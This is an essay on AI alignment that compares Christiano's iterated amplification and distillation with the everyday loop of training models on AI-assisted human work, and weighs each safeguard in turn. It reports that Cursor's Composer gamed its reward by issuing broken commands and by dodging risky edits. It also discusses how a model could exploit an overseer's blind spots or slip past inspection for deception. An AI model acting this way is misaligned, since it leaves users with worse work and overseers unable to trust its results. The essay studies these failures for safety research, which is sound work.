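# Imitating AI-assisted humans as unintended amplification and distillation

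## How training on AI-assisted work resembles iterated amplification and distillation

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano for building AI systems that are more capable than people but still safe to use. A person works on tasks with the help of AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to imitate what the person and the assistants produce together, and that model becomes the next assistant. Each pass through this cycle is called a round.

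Ordinary work with AI now resembles IDA, although nobody designed it to. Programmers, writers and data labellers use AI tools, AI companies train later models partly on the resulting work, and the same people then use the new models. Some of the reasons for thinking IDA is safe might also apply to this loop if it is like IDA in the ways that matter. If the resemblance is only superficial, the loop could instead pass the tools' mistakes from one model to the next.

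### Imitation learning and its ceiling

Both cycles use imitation learning, in which a developer records what a demonstrator did in many situations and trains a model, the imitation learner, to produce what the demonstrator would produce in the same situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) treats both imitator and demonstrator as policies, meaning rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. This definition covers a programmer working with a coding tool as well as a person working alone. Such a pair, treated as one source of training data, is an assisted demonstrator.

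What the learner picks up depends heavily on what the records contain. GitHub, the code-hosting site, first trained a model to predict a programmer's next edit on pull requests, the bundles of finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general-purpose language model. Pull requests show the final state of the code but omit the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right move was to change nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and training on those produced its first model that beat the general-purpose ones. Much of the AI-assisted work that people publish is also finished work, so a model trained on it has little evidence of how people decided what to keep.

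Training AI to imitate people looks like a safe way to build it because there are harmful things that people do not do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to earn as much reward as it can, whether or not a human would act that way. The argument is about extinction and doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as careless code from a model that accurately imitates a careless programmer.

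Cohen and colleagues proved a related formal result. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. This holds even for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing, and the imitator needs to consult the demonstrator less and less often. The bound is relative to the demonstrator, so when the demonstrator is a programmer with a coding tool, what counts as unlikely also depends on the tool.

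This kind of safety limits ability. A perfect imitator of a person may be faster than the person and cheaper to copy, but it does not solve problems that the person could not solve. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, an essay that predates the formal version of IDA, Christiano writes that the worry for most approaches to controlling AI is that behaviour will go wrong as capabilities grow, whereas the worry for imitation is that performance will fall short, since a human must first be able to do the task in much the same way as the machine.

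### The deliberate scheme

To get around the ceiling, Christiano's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* proposes that the model imitate "a human who has access to a collection of AI assistants", which developers train by the same method. For example, a chess player might want assistants that evaluate moves or identify the key considerations in a position, and would demonstrate those smaller tasks as well as the moves themselves. Christiano adds that the process need not run in separate stages, and that it may be most efficient to give the expert the current version of the AI at all times and train continuously on what the expert does with it. Some companies now train coding tools in much this way.

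IDA sets the same idea out as a recursion. Call the person H and the model after round n A[n]. The starting model, A[0], imitates H working alone. Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for H working with many copies of A[n], and Distill stands for training a single fast model to reproduce what that slower group produces:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

As a program, it takes three lines:

```
A = untrained model
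repeat:
    A = Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The program begins with an untrained model, while the recursion begins with A[0], but the result is the same. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that assistants that answer at random give H no help, so at first the model is in effect learning from H alone.

Suppose the job is that of a personal assistant. H has one copy of A[0] find a time for a weekly meeting, another handle the client's lunch order, and a third handle the client's budget, then combines their answers. The group does better than H could alone in the same time. A[1] learns to give the group's answers directly, and in the next round H works with copies of A[1].

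Repeated rounds could take the model far beyond what one person can do. Suppose H consults two copies of the model in each round and distillation loses nothing. Then A[0] does the work of one person, A[1] the work of three (H plus two such people), and A[2] the work of seven (H plus two groups of three). A[n] does the work of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, which is 2,047 after ten rounds. Christiano and colleagues describe the hoped-for result as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

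Distillation loses something in practice. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer to which Christiano added comments, uses X for a system's ability, a for the gain from amplification and d for the loss from distillation. A round takes the system from X to X + a − d, so it is worth running only if a is larger than d. This formula covers only ability, and a round that raises ability can still lose some of what made the person's work safe.

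AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained through games against itself, is the usual analogy for iterated amplification and distillation. Its neural network proposed promising moves, and a search procedure called the network many times to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search, and the next search used the improved network. Search is the amplification step, and training the network is the distillation step.

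The analogy with AlphaGo Zero is limited because the rules of Go determine who won, while IDA has no such external objective. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and the AlphaGo Zero family. In IDA, the standard for a good answer exists only in how the person splits up questions and combines the replies, so if the person stops exercising judgment, nothing else in the process supplies that standard.

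Christiano and colleagues tested whether training can work at all without an external standard. They used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program broke up the questions in place of a person. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the recursion can be stable, at least on puzzles. Because no person took part, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can play their part in real work, as Christiano and colleagues say.

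### The unintended loop

Now take a programmer who needs a function that reads dates from a customer file.

1. An AI company releases a model, M[n], inside a coding tool.
2. The tool proposes code that assumes the month comes before the day. The programmer accepts the code, rewrites part of it, or hands over the whole job and looks at what comes back.
3. The programmer publishes the finished code, or the tool's maker keeps a log of the session, or both.
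4. An AI company gathers such code along with a great deal of other material and trains M[n+1] on it.
5. The company puts M[n+1] into the tool, and the programmer starts the next function with it.

If the customer is European, the assumption about dates is a mistake. A programmer who notices it will fix it, and the next model learns from the fixed version. If nobody notices, the mistake enters the training data and looks like something a competent person wrote.

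Published code reaches later models when developers collect public text for training. OpenAI lists source code among the text on which it trained GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic (2026), summarizing the training data for Claude Opus 5, says its web crawl ran from March 2024 to July 2026, when AI coding tools were already in wide use. It is harder to determine how much of that material people wrote with AI help.

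Usage logs bring AI-assisted work into training more directly than public repositories do. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train its models on data from individual users of its Copilot coding tool unless they opted out, with business and enterprise customers excluded. The first item on GitHub's list of data it may collect is "Outputs accepted or modified by you", which is almost by definition the output of an assisted demonstrator. GitHub had already trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and reported that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages as a result. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company may train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans if the user allows it, but excludes commercial and API use. A log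 can preserve what the tool proposed as well as what the programmer kept, while a public repository usually holds only the code that was kept.

A better-known training loop has no person in it. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes models that generate the data for later models and, over time, lose information about the material they were meant to represent. Researchers often call the damaging form of this process "model collapse", in which rare content disappears and errors grow. In the unintended loop, a person between one model and the next can discard, correct or add to the first model's output. How much difference this makes depends on a few quantities.

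- The **assisted share**, α, is the fraction of the training data that assisted demonstrators produced.
- The **catch rate**, c, is the fraction of the tool's errors that the person removes before keeping the output.
- **Selection** is the keeping of some AI outputs and the discarding of others, which changes what the next model learns even when none of the outputs contains an error.

If the tool makes a mistake in a fraction e of its outputs, then after the person's check a fraction e(1 − c) of the assisted work still contains one, as does a fraction αe(1 − c) of the whole training data. To use invented figures, if 40% of the data is assisted work, the tool errs 10% of the time and people catch 70% of the errors, then 1.2% of the data contains a mistake from the previous model. This estimate covers one round and leaves out the mistakes people make themselves. It also treats c as fixed, though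 in practice c surely varies with the task, the programmer and the kind of help.

### Three kinds of assistance

An **accepted suggestion** is a short piece of work that a tool proposes and a person uses unchanged. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a clear case in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model predicts the programmer's next action, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor turns acceptances and rejections into a reward for reinforcement learning. In the paper's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore selects for showing a suggestion only when p is above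 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In each round, Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

The programmer has written or approved everything around the suggestion, which keeps the result close to what they were going to do anyway. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, an essay on how to think about language models, places autocomplete at the safest end of a spectrum, because even a perfected version would never "turn rogue" unless the user was about to type something rogue. That seems right for a tool that only predicts the user, but less clearly right for one that developers have trained to make suggestions that users accept. Pressing a key to accept a line is a weaker endorsement than typing it, so people accept some lines they would not have written.

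With an **edited draft**, the tool produces a longer piece and the person reworks it. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* is an example. Its author gave Claude Opus 4 some earlier writing and rough bullet points, and had the model predict the finished post. The author then combined several of the predictions, made significant edits and wrote some parts from scratch. A model trained on that essay is trained on a mixture of the author's sentences and Claude's, with no labels to tell them apart. The person has a large influence on the parts they change but may do no more than read the rest, and a reader cannot tell which unchanged sentences they weighed and approved and which they skimmed.

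In a **delegated task**, the person states what they want, the tool does the work, and the person judges the outcome. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains a coding agent called Composer on users' responses to its work, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with real users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalized for discarded examples. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor found and corrected both problems. They could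 arise because Composer was trained on scores for outcomes, without demonstrations of how a person would have done the job.

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* puts full delegation at the far end of its spectrum for a related reason. A tool that predicts what the user would write is imitating a real person, so its predictions can be right or wrong. If the tool instead plays a helpful assistant who does everything, there is no real person to check the imitation against.

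### Where the two cycles match

| Part of the cycle | IDA | Unintended loop |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | H with copies of A[n] | Many people, each with the tools they happen to use |
| Amplification | H splits the task and combines the answers | People accept, edit or delegate |
| Distillation | Developers train A[n+1] to imitate the group's output | Companies train on published work and on logs |
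| Next round | A[n+1] becomes H's assistant | The company releases M[n+1] in its tools |
| Standard of good work | H's judgment | Users' judgment, along with tests, automatic graders and rewards |

The order of the steps matches well. A person and a model do work that neither would have done alone, a later model learns from it, and people use the later model to do more. One can even write the unintended loop in the notation of IDA, with the training data for the next model as a mixture:

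data for M[n+1] = α · Amplify(people, M[n]) + (1 − α) · everything else

IDA is the case where α equals 1 and someone has carefully chosen the person and the way of working. In the unintended loop, the rest of the training data includes work people did without AI help, which may keep the next model closer to unaided human practice, and unchecked model output, which may move it further away.

The match is poorer at the start and end of the cycle. IDA starts from a model that imitates H, so H's assistants are at first copies of H, whereas a programmer's coding tool never began as a copy of that programmer. Distillation also differs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty holds near a "base policy", a model that purely predicts. Imitation produces the base policy, and further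 training moves the finished model some distance away from it. Cursor's two systems show how a person's judgment can enter that further training as a reward, without the model copying anyone's work. No one runs the loop as a safety scheme either, so it has none of IDA's safeguards built in.

The comparison is therefore an analogy, and evidence has to show how far it holds. One question is whether, if a programmer working with a tool is honest about what the code does or keeps the user informed and in control, a model trained on their joint work behaves the same way, and whether its successor still does several rounds later. Another is whether problems accumulate over those rounds, such as errors people fail to catch, habits of the tool they stop noticing, or a narrowing of style from thousands of small acceptances. The answers could well differ between an accepted line of code and a delegated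 project. The loop may work something like IDA if people catch most errors and put real judgment into the result, but if they approve whatever the tool produces, it is closer to a model training on its own output, with a person credited as the author.

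## The safeguards in the deliberate scheme and what ordinary work has instead

Each of IDA's safeguards addresses one way a round could leave the next model less safe than the last, but nobody finished building them. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the scheme as a template with "slots" for the amplifying and distilling procedures, and says that filling them would take abilities that AI developers did not yet have. In the same year, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. The announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), lists six obstacles that Christiano thought might "totally kill" it. Any comparison with ordinary work is therefore between a design that was never fully built and a practice already in use, whose faults can be observed.

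| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | How far anyone took it | Nearest thing in ordinary AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant learns by narrow imitation | The model finds harmful strategies that no person would use | Tests on puzzles, with a program in the person's place | Nothing |
| Chosen overseer who knows that a model will copy the work | Careless or ill-meant demonstrations | Proposal | Hiring, professional standards, liability |
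| Splitting tasks | The person approves work too big to judge | Tests on puzzles; plans for tests with people | Small functions, code review |
| Reliability amplification | Rare random failures pile up | A short program by Christiano | Second reviewers, automated tests |
| Security amplification | One misleading input corrupts the whole system | A sketch that Christiano later found insufficient | Differences between people |
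| Informed oversight | The model exploits what the overseer doesn't know | Open problem | Session logs, questions to the tool |
| Adversarial training | Rare but disastrous failures | Trials on narrow tasks | Security testing, bug reports |
| Corrigibility | Models drift out of the user's control | A hoped-for property, in dispute | The user can reject the work or drop the tool |
| Check before each round | A faulty model becomes the next assistant | Proposal | The AI company's own tests before release |

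### The first model and the person it copies

Cotra places training methods on a spectrum. At one end, developers reward a model for results that please people and leave it free to find new ways of getting them. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the model pursues a proxy, and the best way to score well on a proxy can be disastrous even if it is almost right. Imitation is at the other end, and IDA begins there. Each later round of IDA should also use methods narrow enough to add no new behaviour of their own.

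But A[0] must also be good enough to be worth delegating to. Cotra assumes that imitation can bring it close to human ability, and says that this would take a much more powerful form of imitation learning than existed at the time. OpenAI's early tests on puzzles did not address this, since no person took part. Christiano and Amodei wrote in OpenAI's announcement of that work that later versions were "likely to include feedback from actual humans".

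Coding tools do not start this way, and training them on rewards can produce the behaviour that narrow imitation should prevent. For example, Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken commands that no programmer had demonstrated.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that with perfect training and endless rounds, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The choice of H matters because the safety of such a tree depends on who the people are and how they work. Developers can control both, and Hubinger hopes that those people will then do all the steering, with none coming from ideas that merely spread well.

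H could go wrong even with good intentions. In a comment below *Prize for probable problems*, Eric Langlois described a tempting mistake in which H asks the assistants what each of many actions would lead to and how good that outcome would be, then picks the best action. If H misjudges even a few outcomes, a long enough search will find those outcomes. Langlois doubted that anyone could write down rules to prevent such mistakes.

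Most AI-assisted work has no H in this sense. The programmer with the date function is thinking of the customer, not the next model. GitHub's volunteers, who let the company record their editing sessions, were closer to IDA's overseer than strangers whose public code a web crawler collects. But the strangers' code has the advantage of a practical test that H's demonstrations may never get. A date function written for a customer, for example, has to read the customer's dates.

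### Splitting the work

Splitting a task into pieces keeps H from approving something too big to judge. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes an overseer with between 15 minutes and a day for each piece, who reads as much of it as time allows and can look at whatever the assistants send back. It is unclear how many hard problems can be divided this way. Saunders asks whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if no member understood the material and each had only 15 minutes with the book. Ought, a non-profit, planned experiments with people to study questions like this one.

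Programmers also split work into functions and into changes small enough for a colleague to review. A programmer who accepts an AI tool's suggestions one line at a time has already divided up the problem. If they delegate a whole project instead, the tool divides it up and they have to judge the finished result, which IDA tries to keep H from having to do.

Dividing a task into small pieces loses context, however. A programmer who knows that the customer is in Lyon reads 03/04/2026 as the third of April, but someone assigned only to convert that string into a date can't tell whether it means the third of April or the fourth of March. Ordinary work has an advantage over IDA here because one person usually sees the whole job.

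### Random errors and shared errors

Splitting a task also gives it more chances to fail. Suppose each assistant fails at random 1% of the time and H combines ten of their answers. If one bad answer spoils the result, the result is bad with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the next model copies that result and H consults ten copies of it, the probability rises to 63%, and after one more round failure is almost certain.

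In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to reverse this. Three copies of the model discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. The simplest case is a majority vote on a question with one right answer. If each copy errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority errs when exactly two copies err or all three do:

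3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

With ε at 1%, this is about 0.03%. A ten-part task built from such votes fails about 0.3% of the time, so the system is more reliable at the end of the round than at the start, but the task takes thirty calls to the model instead of ten.

Now suppose all three copies make a tenth of their errors together. Voting can't correct these shared errors, which occur 0.1% of the time. Each copy makes other errors 0.9% of the time, and two or more copies do so at once about 3 × 0.009² of the time, or 0.024%. The majority's error rate is then about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. A ten-part task fails about 1.2% of the time, slightly more than the 1% at the start, so errors grow from one round to the next.

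| Fraction of errors that all three share | Majority of three errs | Ten-part task fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| One half | 0.51% | 5% |
| All | 1% | 10% |

Extra voters barely help, since a hundred of them would still make the shared 0.1% of errors. If H combines k answers and the copies share a fraction s of their errors, a round cannot bring the failure rate much below ksε. Voting can therefore bring the failure rate below ε only if ks is less than 1. With ten answers, the copies would have to share less than a tenth of their errors.

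People who use the same popular model are likely to share many errors, because they are consulting copies of the same network. Suppose three programmers at different companies ask for a function that reads dates, and all three get one that assumes the month comes first. If a reviewer asks the same model to check the code, it may well make the same assumption again. A developer who later collects training data finds the mistake in three unrelated projects, and the agreement looks like evidence that the code is correct. Switching to a rival's model is only a partial remedy if both companies trained on much the same public code.

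IDA is no better protected against such errors, and may be less protected, since all its voters are copies of A[n]. Ordinary work has checks that don't depend on any model's judgment. A test that runs the function on a real French customer file will fail even if the three programmers and their tools all missed the error, and so will the customer's first invoice. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch such errors themselves.

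Voting is also limited on tasks such as writing, where many answers are good. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies can't recognize good answers that differ from their own, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. An editor who can tell a sound paragraph from an unsound one, without having written either, has the ability these copies lack.

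### Inputs that mislead every copy

Some inputs could mislead every copy at once, which would make voting useless. Saunders's examples include a misleading philosophical argument and a blackmail threat. The first copy misled could pass the same input to the others, so the risk rises with the number of copies. Security amplification aims to make such inputs much harder to find.

Christiano restricted what any one overseer sees. Each overseer handles only inputs from a fixed list and passes everything else along unread, for other copies to handle in pieces. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a list of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a list of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller list is enough for every two-word phrase and the larger for every seven-word phrase. With the smaller list, one could write down H's response to every input and replace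 H with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and that this version of IDA would learn from that instead of learning to reason from people.

Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for an objection to this plan. When simple parts pass messages to one another, the combined system very easily becomes able to carry out any computation. An attacker could then supply an input that works as a program and have the system run it without any single overseer seeing anything suspicious. Saunders added that hiding most of the input from each part could also make an attack harder to notice. Christiano later accepted that the method could not work on its own, but still thought the basic approach plausible.

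Ordinary work has none of these safeguards. A coding tool reads entire files and web pages, and so does the person using it. Ordinary work does have variety among people and their tools. An argument that fools one editor may not fool the next, because two people with different training and tools are less alike than two copies of A[n]. This protection weakens as more people rely on the same model.

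### What the overseer can see

An overseer who scores a model's work may not know everything the model knows. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains when this matters, using an agent B that scores the actions of an agent A. A does best by doing what B really wants, unless A can predict where B's scores are wrong. A can then gain by exploiting those mistakes, even if B is smarter. In Christiano's example, a judge may know far more about art than a painter and still not know which picture the painter copied.

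IDA has two safeguards. First, H works with many copies of the model, so the group should be more capable than the single model it oversees. Second, the group should be able to look inside that model and see how it reached its output. Christiano was least able to promise this second safeguard, and the list of possible fatal obstacles includes the chance that informed oversight is impossible "even if amplification works quite well".

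A programmer who delegates a task sees the finished code and perhaps a log of the commands the tool ran. The programmer can ask for an explanation, but it comes from the same model that wrote the code. The tool is also often more capable with the relevant software library than the programmer overseeing it. Code review adds little oversight if the reviewer sees only the final changes.

Adversarial training deals with failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, train it on them and search again. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) borrows Christiano's distinction between acceptable behaviour, which the model must show every time, and good performance, which it only has to show on average. An overseer can then concentrate on the few failures that would be unacceptable.

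Adversarial training has had the most realistic trial of these safeguards. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They then gave human testers a software tool for finding continuations that slipped through, and trained the classifier on what the testers found. Afterwards the testers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but they could still find them. Filtering injuries out of fiction is also a much narrower task than the open-ended work a model might do.

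Software gets similar checks. Security researchers attack it, testers feed it strange inputs, and users report what breaks. Essays and spreadsheets are seldom tested this way. Even for software, testing usually improves the program but not the model that helped write it, unless the repaired version ends up in later training data.

### Corrigibility in small pieces

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. This property matters for repeated rounds because flaws in it might be corrected along the way. A model with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants would pass the mistake on if it built successors to share its own preferences. A corrigible model prefers successors that share the user's preferences, and even a rough picture of the user is enough to predict that the user would want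 that picture improved. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. He concedes that a model that has learned to be corrigible can still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The dispute is over whether corrigibility survives when tasks are split up as IDA requires. Christiano gave the largest prize, $5,000, to Wei Dai, who argued that it might not. People can be helpful without being able to explain how. A translator who sees a whole sentence draws on knowledge that no rule book contains, and can't use much of it when shown only a few words at a time. Working out what a user would object to seems to depend on the same kind of knowledge. An overseer who learned only from small pieces could take every request literally.

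Saunders gives an example of how splitting a task can go wrong. The task "What action does the user want me to take?" seems to divide naturally into finding out the user's values and then finding the best action according to those values. Each part looks harmless, but together they yield an action that fits a rough guess about the user's values as closely as possible, and neither part includes asking the user or leaving room for correction.

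Christiano replied that some loss of skill is tolerable. A system that translates badly can consult human translators, provided it does so safely, and one that misunderstands its user has made an ordinary mistake as long as it doesn't try to prevent the user from fixing it. Both sides argued mostly from analogy. *The limits of corrigibility* is more pessimistic than either side. It argues that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility depends on first working out what human values are, and that this matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

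In ordinary work the person keeps control more crudely, by deleting the suggestion or closing the tool. The person also sees the whole request, so Dai's worry about small pieces applies less. But published work records little of this. If the programmer calls the customer to ask whether the day or the month comes first in dates, the repository will contain a function that puts the day first, and a model trained on it can learn the format without learning that the programmer checked with the customer.

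### A check before each new round

Hubinger compares two ways of keeping a faulty model from becoming the next assistant. Both start from imitative amplification (IDA by pure imitation), which trains a model M. In the first, the person and the current model inspect M together whenever developers update the model that M is learning to imitate. They look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using adversarial attacks and tools that show what happens inside M. In the second, developers train M directly on the inspectors' verdict, so that it learns both to imitate and to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

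The main attraction of a separate check is that the inspecting group is always at least as strong as the systems M learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and a deceptive model might escape detection even by a stronger inspector. Hubinger therefore wants checks frequent enough to catch deception as it begins. It might be easier to test for a property that rules out deception, such as choosing outputs by a fixed standard regardless of their consequences. A practical weakness of a separate check is that a model nobody can see into may never pass it.

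Training on the verdict might keep deception from arising, but the verdict can then no longer serve as evidence of whether the model is deceptive. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, points out that training against an observed fault makes the fault disappear without showing whether its cause has gone too. Gillen compares this to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks, but to make that promise the builder also needs a theory of how storms differ from lakes, and Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory. This objection applies to a company's tests before release as much as to IDA.

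Companies test new models before releasing them, which is the closest thing the unintended loop has to a check between rounds. But they test only the finished model. Nobody is responsible for comparing M[n+1] with the people and tools whose work it learned from, and Cursor releases new versions of Composer too often for a slow human inspection between them.

### AI-assisted raters

AI laboratories also employ people to compare or score model answers, and some of these raters have AI help. This arrangement falls between IDA and the unintended loop. The company chooses the raters and tells them what a good answer looks like, and the raters know that their judgments will train a model. A rater with an assistant is also a case of amplification, but the rater produces a score, whereas imitative IDA would use a demonstration for the model to copy. A commenter on Cotra's summary argues that this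 difference decides whether IDA is safe: it is safe if the next model imitates the person and assistants, and unsafe if the model tries to maximize a reward they give.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the signal on which developers train the main system. An assistant that finds sources for a rater to read should therefore be less likely to be exploited than one whose verdict goes straight into the score. When developers train on scores, a penalty that keeps the model near its base policy still preserves some of the protection of imitation.

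People are too slow to rate everything. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for H part of the time, for instance on questions where it is confident. The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) considers an AI that asks a human to judge every plan, and estimates that it would need billions or trillions of judgments. Such an AI would have to use a learned substitute for the judge. The substitute may judge differently from the person, and it inherits the person's limits, so it cannot assess a plan using concepts the person has never encountered.

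Raters at least take on the job knowingly. Cursor and GitHub train on the reactions and sessions of people who are mostly customers doing their own work. These people can see the whole project when they judge a model's output, and they have to work with the result, but most of them are not trying to show a model how to do the work.

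## The argument that safety carries over from round to round, and its weak points

The case for IDA is a proof by induction. A mathematician can prove that something holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first one and carries over from each number to the next. In IDA, the model's safety has to carry over from each round to the next. For now, "safety" can mean that the model does nothing harmful that H would refuse to do. The argument has three premises.

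1. H is safe, and so is A[0].
2. If A[n] is safe, so is the group made up of H and copies of A[n].
3. If that group is safe, so is a model that imitates it.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that if A[n] is safe, A[n+1] is safe too. So A[1] is safe, then A[2], and so on, which means people can trust A[20] without understanding it.

The number of rounds matters if the premises hold only most of the time. If each round independently has a 95% chance of preserving safety, ten rounds preserve it about 60% of the time and fifty rounds about 8%. So either the premises have to hold in almost every round, or later rounds have to repair the faults of earlier ones, which is what Christiano hopes corrigibility will do.

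### Counting the people in the tree

Suppose A[0] does nothing at all, like a rock, and H consults two copies of the previous model in each round. A[1] imitates H with two rocks, which is one person working alone. A[2] imitates H with two copies of A[1], or three people, and A[3] imitates seven. If P(n) is the number of people that A[n] imitates, then

P(0) = 0 and P(n+1) = 1 + 2P(n), so P(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

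This count is one round behind the earlier one, in which A[0] already imitated a person. If the imitation is perfect, after ten rounds the model does exactly what an organization of 1,023 copies of H consulting one another would do. Whether A[10] is safe then depends only on whether that organization behaves well.

For an ordinary coding tool, A[0] is M, a language model that developers trained partly by reinforcement learning. The tree has the same number of people as when A[0] was a rock, but each branch now ends in a copy of M, and the number of copies doubles with every round.

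| Round n | People, 2ⁿ − 1 | Copies of M, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 |

More rounds do not dilute M, which always makes up slightly more than half of the tree. But the copies of M sit at the bottom, where they handle the smallest pieces of work, and whatever they contribute has to get past n people to reach the top. If M makes a mistake in a fraction e of its pieces and each person has a catch rate of c, the expected number of M's mistakes in the final answer is

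e × (2(1 − c))ⁿ.

With e at 10% and three rounds, this comes to about 0.02 if people catch 70% of mistakes and about 0.27 if they catch 30%. M's mistakes die out over the rounds if c is above one half and multiply if it is below. If H consults k copies, c has to be above 1 − 1/k for mistakes to die out, which is 90% for ten copies. The same formula applies to any influence that people might notice and remove, such as a stylistic habit. If nobody notices the influence, c is zero and the influence multiplies.

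But developers rarely stop at imitation. Suppose that in every round they first train the model to imitate the group and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. In the tree for A[3], the round-three adjustment appears once at the top, the round-two adjustment appears twice, and the round-one adjustment appears four times. Three training runs have therefore changed the behaviour of all seven imitated people. If the reward was for code that users accept, each of the seven is now slightly more inclined to write such code. Nobody in the tree is above the round-three adjustment, so no one's judgment filters it before the model is deployed.

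Christiano thinks reinforcement learning does little harm here if it is "process-based". He recommends this kind for the distillation step in a debate on the forum LessWrong, part of which appears in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*. An overseer judges and scores each action, perhaps after hearing arguments or consulting AI assistants, and the score does not depend on what happens when the action is carried out. Christiano expects pure imitation to sacrifice too much performance, and has found no persuasive reason to think process-based reinforcement learning is less safe. Michael Cohen, who posts as michaelcohen, partly agrees. But if the overseer discusses a proposed action with a large group before scoring it, Cohen counts that discussion as a consequence too, and a model could learn to propose actions for their effect on the discussion. Neither of them defends rewards like Cursor's,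 which depend on what users do after the tool has acted.

The unintended loop also differs from this tree in a way that limits M's influence. Some of the training data comes from people who worked alone, and their branches stop there. If the assisted share is α and the model reproduces the mixture faithfully, the expected number of people behind one of its answers follows

P(n+1) = 1 + 2α × P(n).

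With α at 40%, this never rises above five people, and the expected number of copies of M falls to about 0.5 after three rounds. With α above 50%, both numbers grow without limit. So a loop with a lot of unaided work in it would pass on little of M, but it would not amplify anyone very much either. The real figures are probably higher than this simple average, because developers favour the better examples and a user's request may look more like assisted work than unaided work.

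### Imitation that is only nearly right

Exact imitation would make premise 3 true by definition. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls exact imitation the most interesting idea in IDA because it would avoid a problem that affects most ways of training AI. Testing whether a program does some job X is easy, but testing whether it does X and nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky imagines a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. The program would pass any test made up of scrambled cubes. An honest programmer would never write such a program, so an exact imitation of that programmer wouldn't either.

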